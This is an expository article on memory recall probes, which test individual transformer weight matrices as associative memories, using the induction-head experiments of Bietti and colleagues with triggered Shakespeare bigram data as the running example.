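# Memory Recall Probes for Language Models and What They Show About Attention

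## Transformers, token transitions and weight matrices as memories

A memory recall probe tests a single weight matrix inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. The tester multiplies the matrix by the vector of a known input and checks whether the input's expected partner scores higher than every other candidate. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) introduced the probes under this name. The paper proposed an account of how attention layers learn to copy patterns that repeat within a text, in which each matrix stores its own list of pairs. Overall accuracy is a poor test of this account because it depends on all the matrices at once.

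### From tokens to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary of $N$ entries. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Each token has an embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers, and so does each position in the sequence. The model first adds the two, so it represents the token $z_t$ at position $t$ as $x_t = w_E(z_t) + p_t$.

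Each layer then takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a channel through which layers communicate. By the second layer, the vector at one position is therefore a sum of several embeddings, some of which may come from other tokens.

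They can only get there through attention, the one operation that moves information between positions. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, distinguish three roles that a token's vector plays in it. The current token supplies a query. Every token up to and including the current one supplies a key, for comparison with the query, and a value, which is the content that the layer passes on. Three matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, produce these from the residual stream, and a fourth, $W_O$, writes the outcome back:

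$$x'_t = W_O W_V \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\, x_s, \qquad a_{ts} = \frac{\exp\big((W_K x_s)^\top (W_Q x_t)\big)}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp\big((W_K x_r)^\top (W_Q x_t)\big)}$$

The softmax makes the weights $a_{ts}$ positive and makes them sum to one. The original formula, in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), also divides each dot product by the square root of the key dimension, but this doesn't affect the argument here. One set of these four matrices forms an attention head, and most models run several heads in parallel in every layer. Keys and queries determine which positions a head takes information from, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it does with that information. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two parts can be separated, and probing one matrix at a time relies on this.

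After attention comes a feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. At the end, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ holds one output vector $w_U(j)$ for each token $j$. The dot product of $w_U(j)$ with the final residual vector is the score of token $j$, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 if the model gave that token a probability of 1, and $\ln 65$, or about 4.17, if it gave each of 65 characters the same probability.

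### Copying a transition from the context

A token transition, or bigram, is a pair of tokens in which the second directly follows the first. Some transitions hold in nearly all text. For example, "Obama" often follows "Barack" (Elhage et al.). A model can store such a transition in its weights and recall it without attention, using only the direct path from embedding to unembedding. Other transitions hold only in the text at hand, such as the first name and surname of a character in a new novel. The weights cannot contain these in advance, so the model has to pick them up from the context. The best-understood mechanism for doing so is the induction head.

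Take a sequence that contains $a, b$, then other tokens, then $a$ again. The mechanism should predict $b$, and it gets there in two steps:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at the position of $b$ puts its weight on the position just before and copies the embedding of $a$ into the residual stream of $b$, in altered form. The vector at $b$ now carries its own identity plus a tag meaning "comes after $a$".
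2. In the second layer, the induction head at the second $a$ uses $a$ as its query. The key that matches is the tag, so the head puts its weight on the position of $b$, takes the embedding of $b$ from there and adds something to the stream that raises the score of $b$.

Without the alteration in the first step, the tag would be identical to the embedding of $a$, and the query would match every $a$ in the sequence just as well, including the current one.

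The model needs two layers because $b$ and the second $a$ have no information in common at the start, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes. A head in the first layer can compare tokens only by identity and position, and neither shows that this particular $b$ came after an $a$. The first layer has to add that information to $b$ before a head in the second layer can use it.

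Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned this intuition into a theorem using a communication puzzle. Alice holds a string of $k$ bits, Bob holds an index, and Bob must output the bit at that index after a single message from Alice. She has to send at least $k$ bits, since she does not know which one Bob needs. The puzzle can be written as a sequence that alternates Bob's symbols with Alice's bits, with a question mark just before the wanted bit and another at the end. A model that solves the induction task outputs the wanted bit. The output of one attention layer is a ratio of sums over positions, so Alice could send Bob her part of the sums and he could add his own. Her message would take roughly $hmp$ bits for $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision, so $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to the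 length of the sequence. With two layers, the number of heads and the embedding dimension can stay constant, and only the precision has to grow, with the logarithm of the length.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads form during a short window early on, in models of every size with more than one layer. Their stronger claim, that these heads account for most of what large models learn from context, rests mainly on correlations. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, predicted when the heads form from batch size and context size alone, with a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed points. Model size made no significant difference. The heads form only if the training text repeats its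 own transitions. None formed when the context was 16 tokens or shorter, or when only 30% of the text chunks contained a repeated transition.

### How a matrix stores pairs

Suppose a matrix should return the vector $v_j$ when it receives the vector $u_i$. The outer product $v_j u_i^\top$ does this. It is a $d \times d$ matrix, and multiplying it by $u_i$ gives $v_j (u_i^\top u_i)$, which is just $v_j$ if $u_i$ has length one. Multiplying it by a vector orthogonal to $u_i$ gives zero. To store many pairs, add up their outer products, each with a weight $\alpha_{ij}$ for the strength of the association:

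$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top$$

This is an associative memory. To look up one pair, multiply from both sides:

$$v_j^\top W u_i = \sum_{k,l} \alpha_{kl}\,(v_j^\top v_l)(u_k^\top u_i) \approx \alpha_{ij}$$

If the $u$ vectors are orthonormal and the $v$ vectors are too, every term vanishes except the one with $k = i$ and $l = j$, so the result is exactly $\alpha_{ij}$. If the vectors are only nearly orthogonal, the other terms add some noise.

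Random vectors are nearly orthogonal when their dimension $d$ is large. If each entry is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/d$, the squared length of a vector is a sum of $d$ terms that average $1/d$, so it is close to one. The dot product of two different vectors is also a sum of $d$ terms, each with mean zero and variance $1/d^2$, so its variance is $1/d$ and its typical size is $1/\sqrt{d}$. That is about 0.09 in 128 dimensions, the size Bietti and colleagues mostly used.

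A rough calculation suggests that these overlaps are small enough for a memory of 65 pairs with $d = 128$, where each pair has weight one and its own input and output. The correct partner scores about 1. A wrong partner's score is the sum of two overlaps of size $1/\sqrt{d}$ and 63 products of two overlaps, which together have a typical size of $\sqrt{2/128 + 63/128^2}$, or about 0.14. The largest of the 64 wrong scores should then usually be around a third, well below the correct one. More pairs or fewer dimensions shrink this gap. Bietti and colleagues did not derive how large $d$ has to be and generally assumed it was large enough.

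Exact orthogonality would remove the noise, but a $d$-dimensional space can hold only $d$ mutually orthogonal vectors. In its survey of work on factual recall, *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) notes that random embeddings let a model store nearly as many facts as it has parameters, while strictly orthogonal embeddings do not reach the best capacity.

Two further properties matter for transformers. First, multiplying an embedding by a random matrix (with entries of variance $1/d$) gives a new vector of about the same length that is nearly orthogonal to the old one and to all the other embeddings. Bietti and colleagues call this a remapping, and it is a ready-made way to produce the tag in the first step of the induction head. Second, the memory is linear. The residual stream contains sums of embeddings, and because $W(u_i + u_k) = W u_i + W u_k$, the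 memory processes each embedding separately and drops those for which it has no entry. However, this means a single matrix cannot store a separate output for the combination of $u_i$ and $u_k$.

When a matrix sits between fixed input and output embeddings, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to it is a weighted sum of outer products of those embeddings. Gradient descent from a random initial matrix therefore ends at a multiple of that matrix plus a memory of the form above.

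### Data with triggers

To study how a model divides its work between weights and context, Bietti and colleagues needed data in which they knew the kind of each transition. They started with tiny Shakespeare, a text file of about one megabyte with 65 distinct characters, which the machine-learning library TensorFlow distributes for character modelling. From it they estimated how often each character occurs and how often each one follows another. Sampling from these frequencies produces gibberish with the letter statistics of Shakespeare. Its transitions are global bigrams, which means their probabilities are the same in every sequence.

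They then made $K$ of the characters trigger tokens. For each new sequence the generator draws an output token $o_k$ for each trigger $q_k$, in most experiments uniformly from the whole vocabulary, and throughout that sequence the trigger's successor is always this one token. With $\pi_b(j \mid i)$ for the Shakespeare frequencies, the probability that $j$ follows $i$ in sequence $n$ is

$$p_n(j \mid i) = \begin{cases} \pi_b(j \mid i) & \text{if } i \text{ is not a trigger} \\ 1 & \text{if } i = q_k \text{ and } j = o_k \\ 0 & \text{if } i = q_k \text{ and } j \ne o_k \end{cases}$$

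In one sequence, $b$ may follow every $a$ and $s$ may follow every $t$, while in the next, both successors are different. A trigger's successor can't be predicted the first time the trigger appears. From the second time on, a model that can copy from context should predict it correctly every time, and accuracy on output tokens counts only these later occurrences.

The triggers are either fixed or random. Fixed triggers are the same characters in every sequence, usually the $K$ most frequent. Random triggers are drawn separately for each sequence according to character frequency, so the model also has to work out which characters are triggers.

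*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) compares triggers to "Avada", which "Kedavra" often follows in texts about Harry Potter. The comparison is a little loose, because that successor is the same in every text and a model could simply memorise it. More usefully, the paper notes that sequences from a pure bigram model often lack consistent repeated patterns, and then no induction head emerges; the triggers guarantee this repetition.

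In a preliminary experiment, Bietti and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on these data, with one attention head per layer and standard feed-forward layers. With two layers, the model reached over 99% accuracy on output tokens after their first occurrence when the triggers were fixed, and 95% when they were random. With one layer it reached around 55%, still far better than blind guessing, which would be right one time in 65. Counting tokens may explain part of this accuracy, since an output token follows every occurrence of its trigger and so tends to be common in its sequence.

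The 55% result shows that training did not lead a one-layer model to a solution. Bietti and colleagues suggest that a single attention layer has difficulty with interactions among three tokens. The result is not an instance of the theorem of Sanford and colleagues, which concerns growth with sequence length. The sequences here had 256 tokens, and one head with 128 dimensions at 32 bits of precision already has $hmp = 4096$, well above what the bound requires at that length.

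The attention weights of the two-layer model fit the induction-head explanation. The first-layer head always attended to the previous token. When the triggers were fixed, the second-layer head responded only to characters that had served as triggers in training, which suggests that the list of triggers was stored somewhere in the attention weights. When the triggers were random, it responded to every repeated character, and the rest of the model had to choose between the copied token and the global prediction.

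### A model with one job per matrix

Such attention weights indicate what a head does on a given text, but not which matrix stores the list of triggers. Finding that matrix is hard in an ordinary transformer because the embeddings change during training and several matrices can share a task. Bietti and colleagues therefore built a simplified two-layer model with one head per layer, no normalisation, and a single one-matrix feed-forward layer after the second attention layer. They trained four matrices and held everything else fixed.

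| Part of the model | Treatment | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Token, position and output embeddings | Frozen at random values | Supply known, nearly orthogonal vectors |
| $W_Q^1$, $W_Q^2$ | Set to the identity | None; the key matrix does the work of both |
| $W_V^1$, $W_O^1$, $W_V^2$ | Frozen at random values | Remap tokens, for instance into the tag "comes after $a$" |
| $W_K^1$ | Trained | Match each position with the one before it |
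| $W_K^2$ | Trained | Match each trigger with its own tag |
| $W_O^2$ | Trained | Turn the remapped token that the second layer has read into its output embedding |
| $W_F$ | Trained | Hold the global bigrams |

The superscripts give the layer. The attention formula depends only on the product of $W_K$ and $W_Q$, so infinitely many pairs of matrices would behave identically. Setting $W_Q$ to the identity removes this ambiguity and turns the attention score into $x_q^\top W_K x_k$, where $x_q$ is the vector of the querying token and $x_k$ is the vector of the token it is compared with. This score has the same form as the lookup in an associative memory, so we can ask which pairs $W_K^1$ and $W_K^2$, now key-query matrices, store.

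Because the other parts are frozen, essentially only one matrix can learn each task. For example, the random $W_V^2$ transforms whatever the second attention layer retrieves, and only $W_O^2$ can learn to map the result to a higher score for the right character. The embeddings are also fixed, so the experimenter can list every pair of vectors each matrix should associate (its target memory) before training starts. Training is still far from trivial because the output depends on products of the trained matrices and passes through a softmax in each layer.

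The role of $W_F$ is the least clear. Its output and that of $W_O^2$ are added together in the residual stream. With fixed triggers, the two need not conflict, since $W_F$ can store global bigrams only for the non-trigger characters. With random triggers, any character may be a trigger in one sequence and not in the next, so the right balance between the two outputs depends on context, and $W_F$ may come to use the attention layer's output as well as the current token.

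## How a recall probe is built and scored

In the simplified model, a trained matrix should store certain pairs of vectors, and the model's frozen parts determine both vectors in every pair. A recall probe can therefore test the matrix on its own, without any text or the other trained matrices.

### From a hypothesis to a score

The output matrix $W_O^2$ is the easiest case. According to Bietti and colleagues, it completes the copying, so if the second attention layer has read an $a$, $W_O^2$ should raise the score of $a$ as the next token. The target memory is then a list that pairs each of the 65 characters with itself.

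The input and output vectors for a character $a$ are different. The frozen matrix $W_V^2$ remaps the embedding of $a$ before it reaches $W_O^2$, so the input vector is $u_a = W_V^2 w_E(a)$. The tester multiplies $u_a$ by $W_O^2$. The result should point towards the output embedding of $a$, so the tester takes its dot product with each candidate, which are the output embeddings $v_j = w_U(j)$ of all 65 characters. If $a$ has the highest score, the matrix has recalled the pair. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026), a study of how the training algorithm affects factual recall, also defines retrieval from a linear associative memory by scores between transformed inputs and candidate outputs.

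The recall score is the fraction of pairs for which this happens. For a matrix $W$ and a target memory with the list of pairs $M$,

$$R(W) = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} \mathbf{1}\Big\{ \arg\max_{j'} \; v_{j'}^\top W u_i = j \Big\}$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the best-scoring candidate $j'$ is the expected partner $j$, and 0 otherwise. In practice, the tester computes every score at once as the matrix product $V^\top W U$, where the columns of $U$ are the input vectors and the columns of $V$ are the candidates, then finds the largest entry in each column. For $W_O^2$ the product is a 65 by 65 table, which takes little compute to recalculate throughout training.

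### The three target memories

The two key-query matrices each need their own list. The partners are previous positions for $W_K^1$ and tags for $W_K^2$. A tag is a token's embedding after the frozen $W_V^1$ and $W_O^1$ remap it.

| Matrix | Target memory | Input | Candidates | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W_K^1$ | $\sum_{t=2}^{T} p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top$ | Position $p_t$ of the query | Positions $p_s$ of the keys | 255 for $T = 256$ |
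| $W_K^2$ | $\sum_{k \in Q} w_E(k)\,\big(W_O^1 W_V^1 w_E(k)\big)^\top$ | Embedding of a trigger | Tags of all tokens | One per possible trigger |
| $W_O^2$ | $\sum_{v=1}^{N} w_U(v)\,\big(W_V^2 w_E(v)\big)^\top$ | Remapped token | Output embeddings of all tokens | 65 |

$Q$ is the set of tokens that can be triggers. It has $K$ members if the triggers are fixed and can include the whole vocabulary if they are random.

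Bietti and colleagues showed that a two-layer transformer with exactly these three matrices implements an induction head, so the memories described in the lists are sufficient for one. But other matrices might also work, and the construction does not establish that training leads to these three. The probes address this open question.

For key-query matrices, the recall formula should use the transpose of $W_K$ in place of $W$. Attention compares different keys for one query, so the query should be the input and the keys the candidates, but the attention score $x_q^\top W_K x_k$ has the query on the left. Without the transpose, a perfect $W_K^1$ would map position $t$ to $t+1$ instead of $t-1$, and its recall would be close to zero.

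The choice of candidates also determines which errors a probe can detect. The probe of $W_K^2$ has only tags as candidates. In the running model, however, a key in the second layer is the sum of the token's own embedding, its position and whatever the first layer has copied there. $W_K^2$ could pick the right tag for every trigger and also respond strongly to the trigger's plain embedding. The head would then put part of its attention weight on earlier occurrences of the trigger instead of on the tokens that follow them, but recall would still be 100%. An experimenter can check for this error by adding the plain embeddings to the candidates.

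*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* defines the position probe for $W_K^1$ with a maximum over all positions, although the model masks later ones. The token at position 10 never attends to position 200, for example, but position 200 can still give the maximum and turn a success into a failure. This makes the probe stricter than the comparison the model makes. Any pair that passes would also pass with the later positions left out, so applying the mask can only raise the score or leave it unchanged.

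Recall with and without the mask probably differs little where the matrix has learned its pairs well. The gradient for $W_K^1$ contains only products of a query with keys at unmasked positions, so training changes the scores of masked positions only through the small overlaps between random embeddings, and those scores stay close to their random starting values. A later position should outscore the correct one mainly where the correct score is weak, and in those cases it would help to report recall both with and without the mask.

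### A worked example

Suppose a matrix should store three pairs: $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$. The tester feeds it each input and obtains these scores:

| Input | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Score of $c$ | Target | Top candidate | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | $b$ | $b$ | 0.7 |
| $b$ | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | $c$ | $c$ | 0.1 |
| $c$ | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | $a$ | $c$ | −0.2 |

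The matrix recalls two of the three pairs, so $R = 2/3$. The formula does not include the margin, which is the target's score minus the best score among the other candidates, so the pair from $b$ to $c$, which passes by 0.1, counts as much as the pair from $a$ to $b$, which passes by 0.7.

A small change in a score can therefore change recall a lot, while a large one can leave it unchanged. If the score of $c$ for input $b$ fell from 0.4 to 0.29, recall would drop to 1/3. If the score of $b$ for input $a$ fell from 0.8 to 0.2, recall would stay the same. With only a few pairs, a recall curve moves in visible steps and can stay flat for a long time while the margins grow or shrink. Reporting margins as well is useful when a claim depends on exactly when a matrix learned something.

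The scores in a row are dot products rather than probabilities, so they can be negative and don't have to add up to one. Adding the same amount to all three would not change which score is highest or the margin.

### Transitions with several successors

The formula assumes that every input has one correct output, but this is false for the global bigrams that the feed-forward matrix $W_F$ should store. In Shakespeare, $t$ may come before $h$, $o$, a space or many other characters, each with its own probability. A matrix that stored only the most common successor of each character would have perfect recall but predict badly.

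Bietti and colleagues therefore score $W_F$ with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. The probe feeds $W_F$ the embedding of a token $i$, turns the resulting scores into probabilities with a softmax, and compares these with the Shakespeare frequencies $\pi_b$:

$$D(W_F) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat p(j \mid i)\, \log \frac{\hat p(j \mid i)}{\pi_b(j \mid i)}, \qquad \hat p(\cdot \mid i) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U W_F\, w_E(i)\big)$$

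Suppose a token has two possible successors with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the matrix predicts 0.99 and 0.01. Its top prediction is correct, but the divergence is $0.99 \ln(0.99/0.6) + 0.01 \ln(0.01/0.4)$, or about 0.46 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Unlike with recall, a lower score is better.

KL divergence is not symmetric, and this formula puts the predicted distribution first. With the true distribution first, the same example gives about 1.18 nats. Training reduces this reversed version, because the average cross-entropy loss equals the entropy of the data plus the divergence from the true distribution to the predicted one. If the matrix gave all its probability to the more common successor, the reversed version would be infinite, while the probe's score would be only $\ln(1/0.6)$, or about 0.51. The probe therefore gives a fairly small penalty to a matrix that has lost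 the rarer successors, and a much larger one to a matrix that predicts transitions that hardly ever occur.

Many of the 4,225 possible character pairs, such as $q$ followed by $z$, never occur in Shakespeare, so their probability there is zero. A softmax never gives exactly zero, so the formula divides a positive number by zero and the divergence is infinite for every matrix. To report finite values, a program has to leave these terms out or replace the zeros with a small number $\varepsilon$. If a matrix puts 1% of its probability on one impossible successor, that error adds about 0.09 nats with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, about 0.18 with $\varepsilon = 10^{-10}$, and nothing if the program skips the term. Two values of $D$ are comparable only if both programs treat zeros the same way.

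*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* runs into the same zeros when it writes down an ideal feed-forward matrix,

$$W_F = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \pi_b(j \mid i)\; w_U(j)\, w_E(i)^\top$$

With nearly orthogonal embeddings, looking up the pair $(i,j)$ in this matrix gives $\log \pi_b(j \mid i)$, and the softmax turns these logarithms back into the right probabilities. But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and a model with such an entry could never predict that successor, even if the transition had just appeared several times in the context. An induction head should be able to make that prediction, so the paper replaces the zero probabilities with a threshold $\varepsilon$. It does this when constructing the ideal matrix, so it doesn't settle what a program should do when measuring the divergence of a trained one.

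When the triggers are fixed, it seems sensible to leave the trigger characters out of the average, because $W_F$ can learn global bigrams only for the other characters. An average over all 65 characters would penalize $W_F$ for not learning global bigrams that the data did not contain.

### Recall does not depend on scale

If every score in a matrix is multiplied by ten, the same candidates still score highest, so recall stays the same. But the model's behaviour can change completely, because the softmax in attention depends on the size of the differences between scores.

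If a query gives the right key a score of 1 and each of the 255 other keys a score of 0, the right key receives $e/(e + 255)$ of the attention, or about 1%, and the head returns little more than an average over the whole sequence. If the matrix is ten times as large, the right key receives $e^{10}/(e^{10} + 255)$, or about 99%, and the head's behavior matches the hypothesis. Recall is 100% in both cases. The right key gets half of the attention when its score is $\ln 255$, or about 5.5.

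The target memories in the table above have this problem themselves if each pair has weight one. With noise-free lookups, $W_K^1$ gives the previous token a share of $e/(t + e - 1)$ at position $t$, which is 23% at position 10 and 1% at position 256. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* therefore also analyses a stronger version, in which positive factors $\tau_1$, $\tau_2$ and $\tau_3$ multiply $W_K^1$, $W_K^2$ and $W_O^2$. If $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are large enough, both heads attend where they should. Apart from a small correction when the sequence starts with $q$, the score of $v$ as the successor of a final token $q$ is then approximately

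$$\log \pi_b(v \mid q) + \tau_3 \cdot \frac{f(v)}{\sum_{v'} f(v')}$$

where $f(v)$ is the number of times $v$ has followed $q$ in the sequence so far. The factor $\tau_3$ sets the weight of the context against the global bigrams. Suppose $v$ has followed $q$ every time in this sequence but does so only 1% of the time in Shakespeare, while another character $u$ follows $q$ half of the time in Shakespeare. With $\tau_3 = 1$, $v$ scores about $-4.6 + 1 = -3.6$ and loses to $u$, which scores $-0.7$. With $\tau_3 = 10$, $v$ scores 5.4 and wins easily. A recall probe of $W_O^2$ would give 100% either way.

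Because recall depends only on how scores are ranked, it can detect the right pairs in a matrix whose entries are still too small to affect predictions much. This is an advantage when testing whether anything is stored yet, but a weakness when testing whether the model uses what it has stored. The divergence for $W_F$ also depends on the size of the scores. If the scores behind a correct prediction of 0.6 and 0.4 become ten times larger, the ranking stays the same, but the prediction changes to 0.98 and 0.02 and the divergence rises from zero to 0.43 nats. Recall and divergence curves on the same plot therefore measure different things, and comparing when they level off needs some caution.

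### What a random matrix would score

A recall score means little without its chance level, which depends on the number of candidates. For $W_O^2$ there are 65 candidates, so a random matrix would score 1/65, or about 1.5%. Chance is the same for $W_K^2$ if all 65 tags are candidates. If only the tags of five fixed triggers are included, chance rises to 20%, so any report of the score should list the candidates.

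For $W_K^1$ with 256 positions and no mask, chance accuracy is 1/256, or about 0.4%. With the mask, the number of candidates grows along the sequence, so a random guess is right half the time at position 2 and one time in 256 at position 256. Averaged over positions 2 to 256, chance accuracy is about 2%. A score for only the first few positions would have a much higher baseline.

A random matrix can also score well by chance when the list is short. With 65 pairs, it recalls one on average, and about one time in fifty it recalls four or more, a score of at least 6%. With five fixed triggers and 65 candidate tags, it recalls at least one pair, and so scores at least 20%, about 7% of the time. A single 20% reading from $W_K^2$ early in training is therefore weak evidence of learning. A rise that continues over many readings, or appears in several training runs, is much stronger evidence.

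*Constant-Memory Recall* (2026) shows why recall scores should be reported with a chance baseline. The paper tests whole models, not single matrices, on the recall of 32 pairings. It reports every result beside the chance level of 0.031 and counts a model as having learned the task if it scores above three times chance. A model that stores its associations in a matrix scored 0.9995 on average. A transformer scored 0.028, which a reader without the baseline might mistake for a small amount of learning. It had learned none of the pairings, although its training loss had fallen. No run from a search over eleven other transformer configurations, with up to 44.6 million parameters, passed the threshold. The cause is unresolved, so the result is not evidence that transformers cannot do the task.

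### Trained classifiers and memorisation tests

In research on language models, "probe" more often means a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the text from a model's internal activity. If the classifier succeeds, they conclude that the activity contains information about that property. But the classifier may learn the task itself, which would weaken this conclusion.

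In the simplified model, the 65 token embeddings are random vectors in 128 dimensions, so they are almost certainly linearly independent, and some linear map sends each of them to any chosen partner. A linear classifier trained to return $b$ for $a$, $c$ for $b$ and so on could therefore reach 100% accuracy even if the transformer had learned none of the pairs. Testing the classifier on characters left out of its training would not help much, because the partner of $a$ contains no information about the partner of $z$. A recall probe has no parameters to train, so any pairs it recovers were either already stored in the matrix or matched by chance.

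In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) used trained classifiers to test whether different kinds of memorised text correspond to different attention patterns in Pythia, a family of openly available language models with known training data. They trained convolutional neural networks, which are common in image recognition, to classify passages from the attention weights alone. With an existing four-class scheme, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was only 64.7% in the worst class. With a new three-class scheme, it was at least 89.0% in every class. They limited the training data and time so that the networks could learn only patterns that stand out clearly.

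This reduces the risk that the classifier solves the task itself, but does not remove all ambiguity. Repeated phrases leave diagonal lines in the attention weights and also make a passage easier to complete by guessing. A network could therefore separate the classes by detecting repetition, whatever mechanism the model used to produce the continuation. However, the method did not require anyone to specify in advance which vectors a matrix should connect. A recall probe needs that specification, which is often impossible to give for a large pre-trained model.

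Behavioural tests of memorisation use only the model's output. For every training passage that Dentan and colleagues counted as memorised, the model was given the first 32 tokens and produced exactly the next 32. This shows that the model as a whole reproduces the text, which no recall probe can show. It does not show which matrix is responsible, and the model can produce a correct continuation without having memorised it. Dentan and colleagues found that the model could guess a significant proportion of these passages, because the opening already determined much of what followed.

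The two methods also use "memory" in different senses. The target memory for $W_O^2$ pairs each character with itself. This is a general rule for copying that works just as well on sequences the model has never seen, so a high recall score for $W_O^2$ does not mean that the model has memorised any Shakespeare. Only the probe of $W_F$ concerns statistics of the training text. A model could therefore have perfect recall in all three attention matrices and fail every behavioural test of memorisation, or pass such a test through matrices that nobody has probed.

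### Where the method comes from

Matrix associative memories are about fifty years old. *Illustrating a neural model of logic computations* (Mizraji, 2012) traces them to work by Anderson and Kohonen in 1972 and by Cooper in 1974, who used them as models of the brain. Kohonen called them correlation matrix memories. The input might be a pattern of neural activity for a person's face, and the output a pattern for the person's name. The matrix is the same sum of outer products as in a transformer. An input that resembles several stored inputs produces a blend of their outputs, weighted by similarity.

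Such a matrix stores each pair across all its entries. This made the theory attractive to brain researchers, since damage to some connections need not destroy any one memory. It also means nobody can find a stored pair by inspecting individual weights. The only way to read the matrix is to give it an input and look at the output, as a recall probe does. The probe then forces a choice among candidates, which turns the output vector into a right or wrong answer.

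Mizraji also describes an extension for cases in which the right output depends on a context as well as an input. The matrix receives the Kronecker product of the two vectors, which contains every product of an entry of one with an entry of the other. Different combinations of input and context then have nearly orthogonal vectors, so each combination can have its own output. This isn't possible if the memory receives only the sum of the two vectors. However, the Kronecker product of two vectors of 128 numbers has 16,384 numbers. The transformer in Bietti and colleagues' experiments handles context through attention and doesn't need this product.

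In 2021, Elhage and colleagues read transformers in a similar way. They multiplied a head's weight matrices together with the embeddings to get two tables over the vocabulary. One contains the attention score between every pair of tokens, and the other shows how much attending to each token changes the score of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so the tables have to be summarized. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to judge whether a head copies. The recall score of $W_O^2$ also summarizes a table of the second kind. It is the fraction of tokens that raise their own score more than that of any other token.

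*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* credits the recall metric to three papers, by Bietti and colleagues, Dar and colleagues (*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, 2022), and Geva and colleagues (*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, 2023). Dar and colleagues interpreted a model's parameters by expressing them in terms of its vocabulary. In *Inspecting Head Behavior through Pattern Projections*, McCormick (2025) does something similar for a single head by merging the query and key matrices into one, multiplying a token's embedding by it, and comparing the resulting "pattern vector" with every embedding in the vocabulary by cosine similarity. The most similar tokens suggest what the head responds to.

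That procedure is almost a recall probe, but it has no target memory. Without one, it is useful for exploration, but a researcher has to decide after seeing a sensible-looking list of tokens whether it means anything. A target memory fixes the right answers beforehand, so the matrix can fail the test.

Researchers still use the measure in much the same form. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) trains two-layer transformers on an induction task with three optimisers (the algorithms that update the weights) and varies the batch size. It reports the value matrix's recall accuracy alongside a behavioural measure, the fraction of all $N \times N$ combinations of trigger and output token that the model can copy from context. The behavioural test needs every combination because any trigger may come with any output, while the recall test needs only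 $N$ pairs because the value matrix only has to carry a token's identity through to the prediction.

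## Which attention matrix learns first, and what the loss curve hides

Bietti and colleagues tracked loss, accuracy, and recall scores for the simplified model's three attention matrices throughout training. They temporarily froze some of the matrices to find out which can learn before the others have.

### The freezing experiment

To isolate copying, they removed the feed-forward matrix $W_F$ and computed the loss only on output tokens from the second occurrence of each trigger onwards. Each sequence had five random triggers with uniformly drawn output tokens, and the embeddings had the usual 128 dimensions. Every iteration used 512 new sequences of 256 characters, so the model could not reach high accuracy by memorising particular sequences.

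Training lasted 1,000 iterations. In each of four conditions, one or two matrices kept their random starting values until iteration 300 and then trained with the rest. Before iteration 300, the loss curves show what the model can learn by training only the other matrices.

| Frozen until iteration 300 | Trained from the start | Outcome while frozen |
|---|---|---|
| $W_O^2$ | $W_K^1$, $W_K^2$ | No learning |
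| $W_K^1$ and $W_K^2$ | $W_O^2$ | $W_O^2$ learns the correct pairs, but accuracy stays poor |
| $W_K^2$ | $W_O^2$, $W_K^1$ | $W_O^2$ learns; $W_K^1$ has difficulty |
| $W_K^1$ | $W_O^2$, $W_K^2$ | $W_O^2$ learns; $W_K^2$ learns more easily than $W_K^1$ does in the row above |

With $W_O^2$ frozen, the key-query matrices had no useful signal to learn from. They can only change which tokens the second layer attends to, and a random $W_O^2$ maps the correct token to an arbitrary vector, which is as likely to lower that token's score as to raise it.

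In the second condition, both key-query matrices were random and attention was close to uniform. The second layer returned an average over all the tokens so far, which reflects how often each character has occurred but not where. $W_O^2$ still learned to map each character to itself, because the right output token is always in that average. Accuracy stayed poor because the average is nearly the same whichever trigger comes last, so even a model that could identify all five output tokens of a sequence could not determine which one belongs to the current trigger. Once $W_O^2$ had learned this mapping, the key-query matrices could learn their own associations, and accuracy eventually became nearly perfect.

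The last two conditions compare the key-query matrices. $W_K^2$ was easier to learn without a trained $W_K^1$ than $W_K^1$ was without a trained $W_K^2$, which Bietti and colleagues take as a sign that the second layer learns before the first. This makes sense because a tag that the first layer attaches to a token is useless until the second layer can match it, whereas a random $W_K^1$ still copies a little of every earlier token into each position, giving $W_K^2$ some weak tags to match. Training the two together seemed to work better than training either alone, perhaps because progress in one makes the other more useful.

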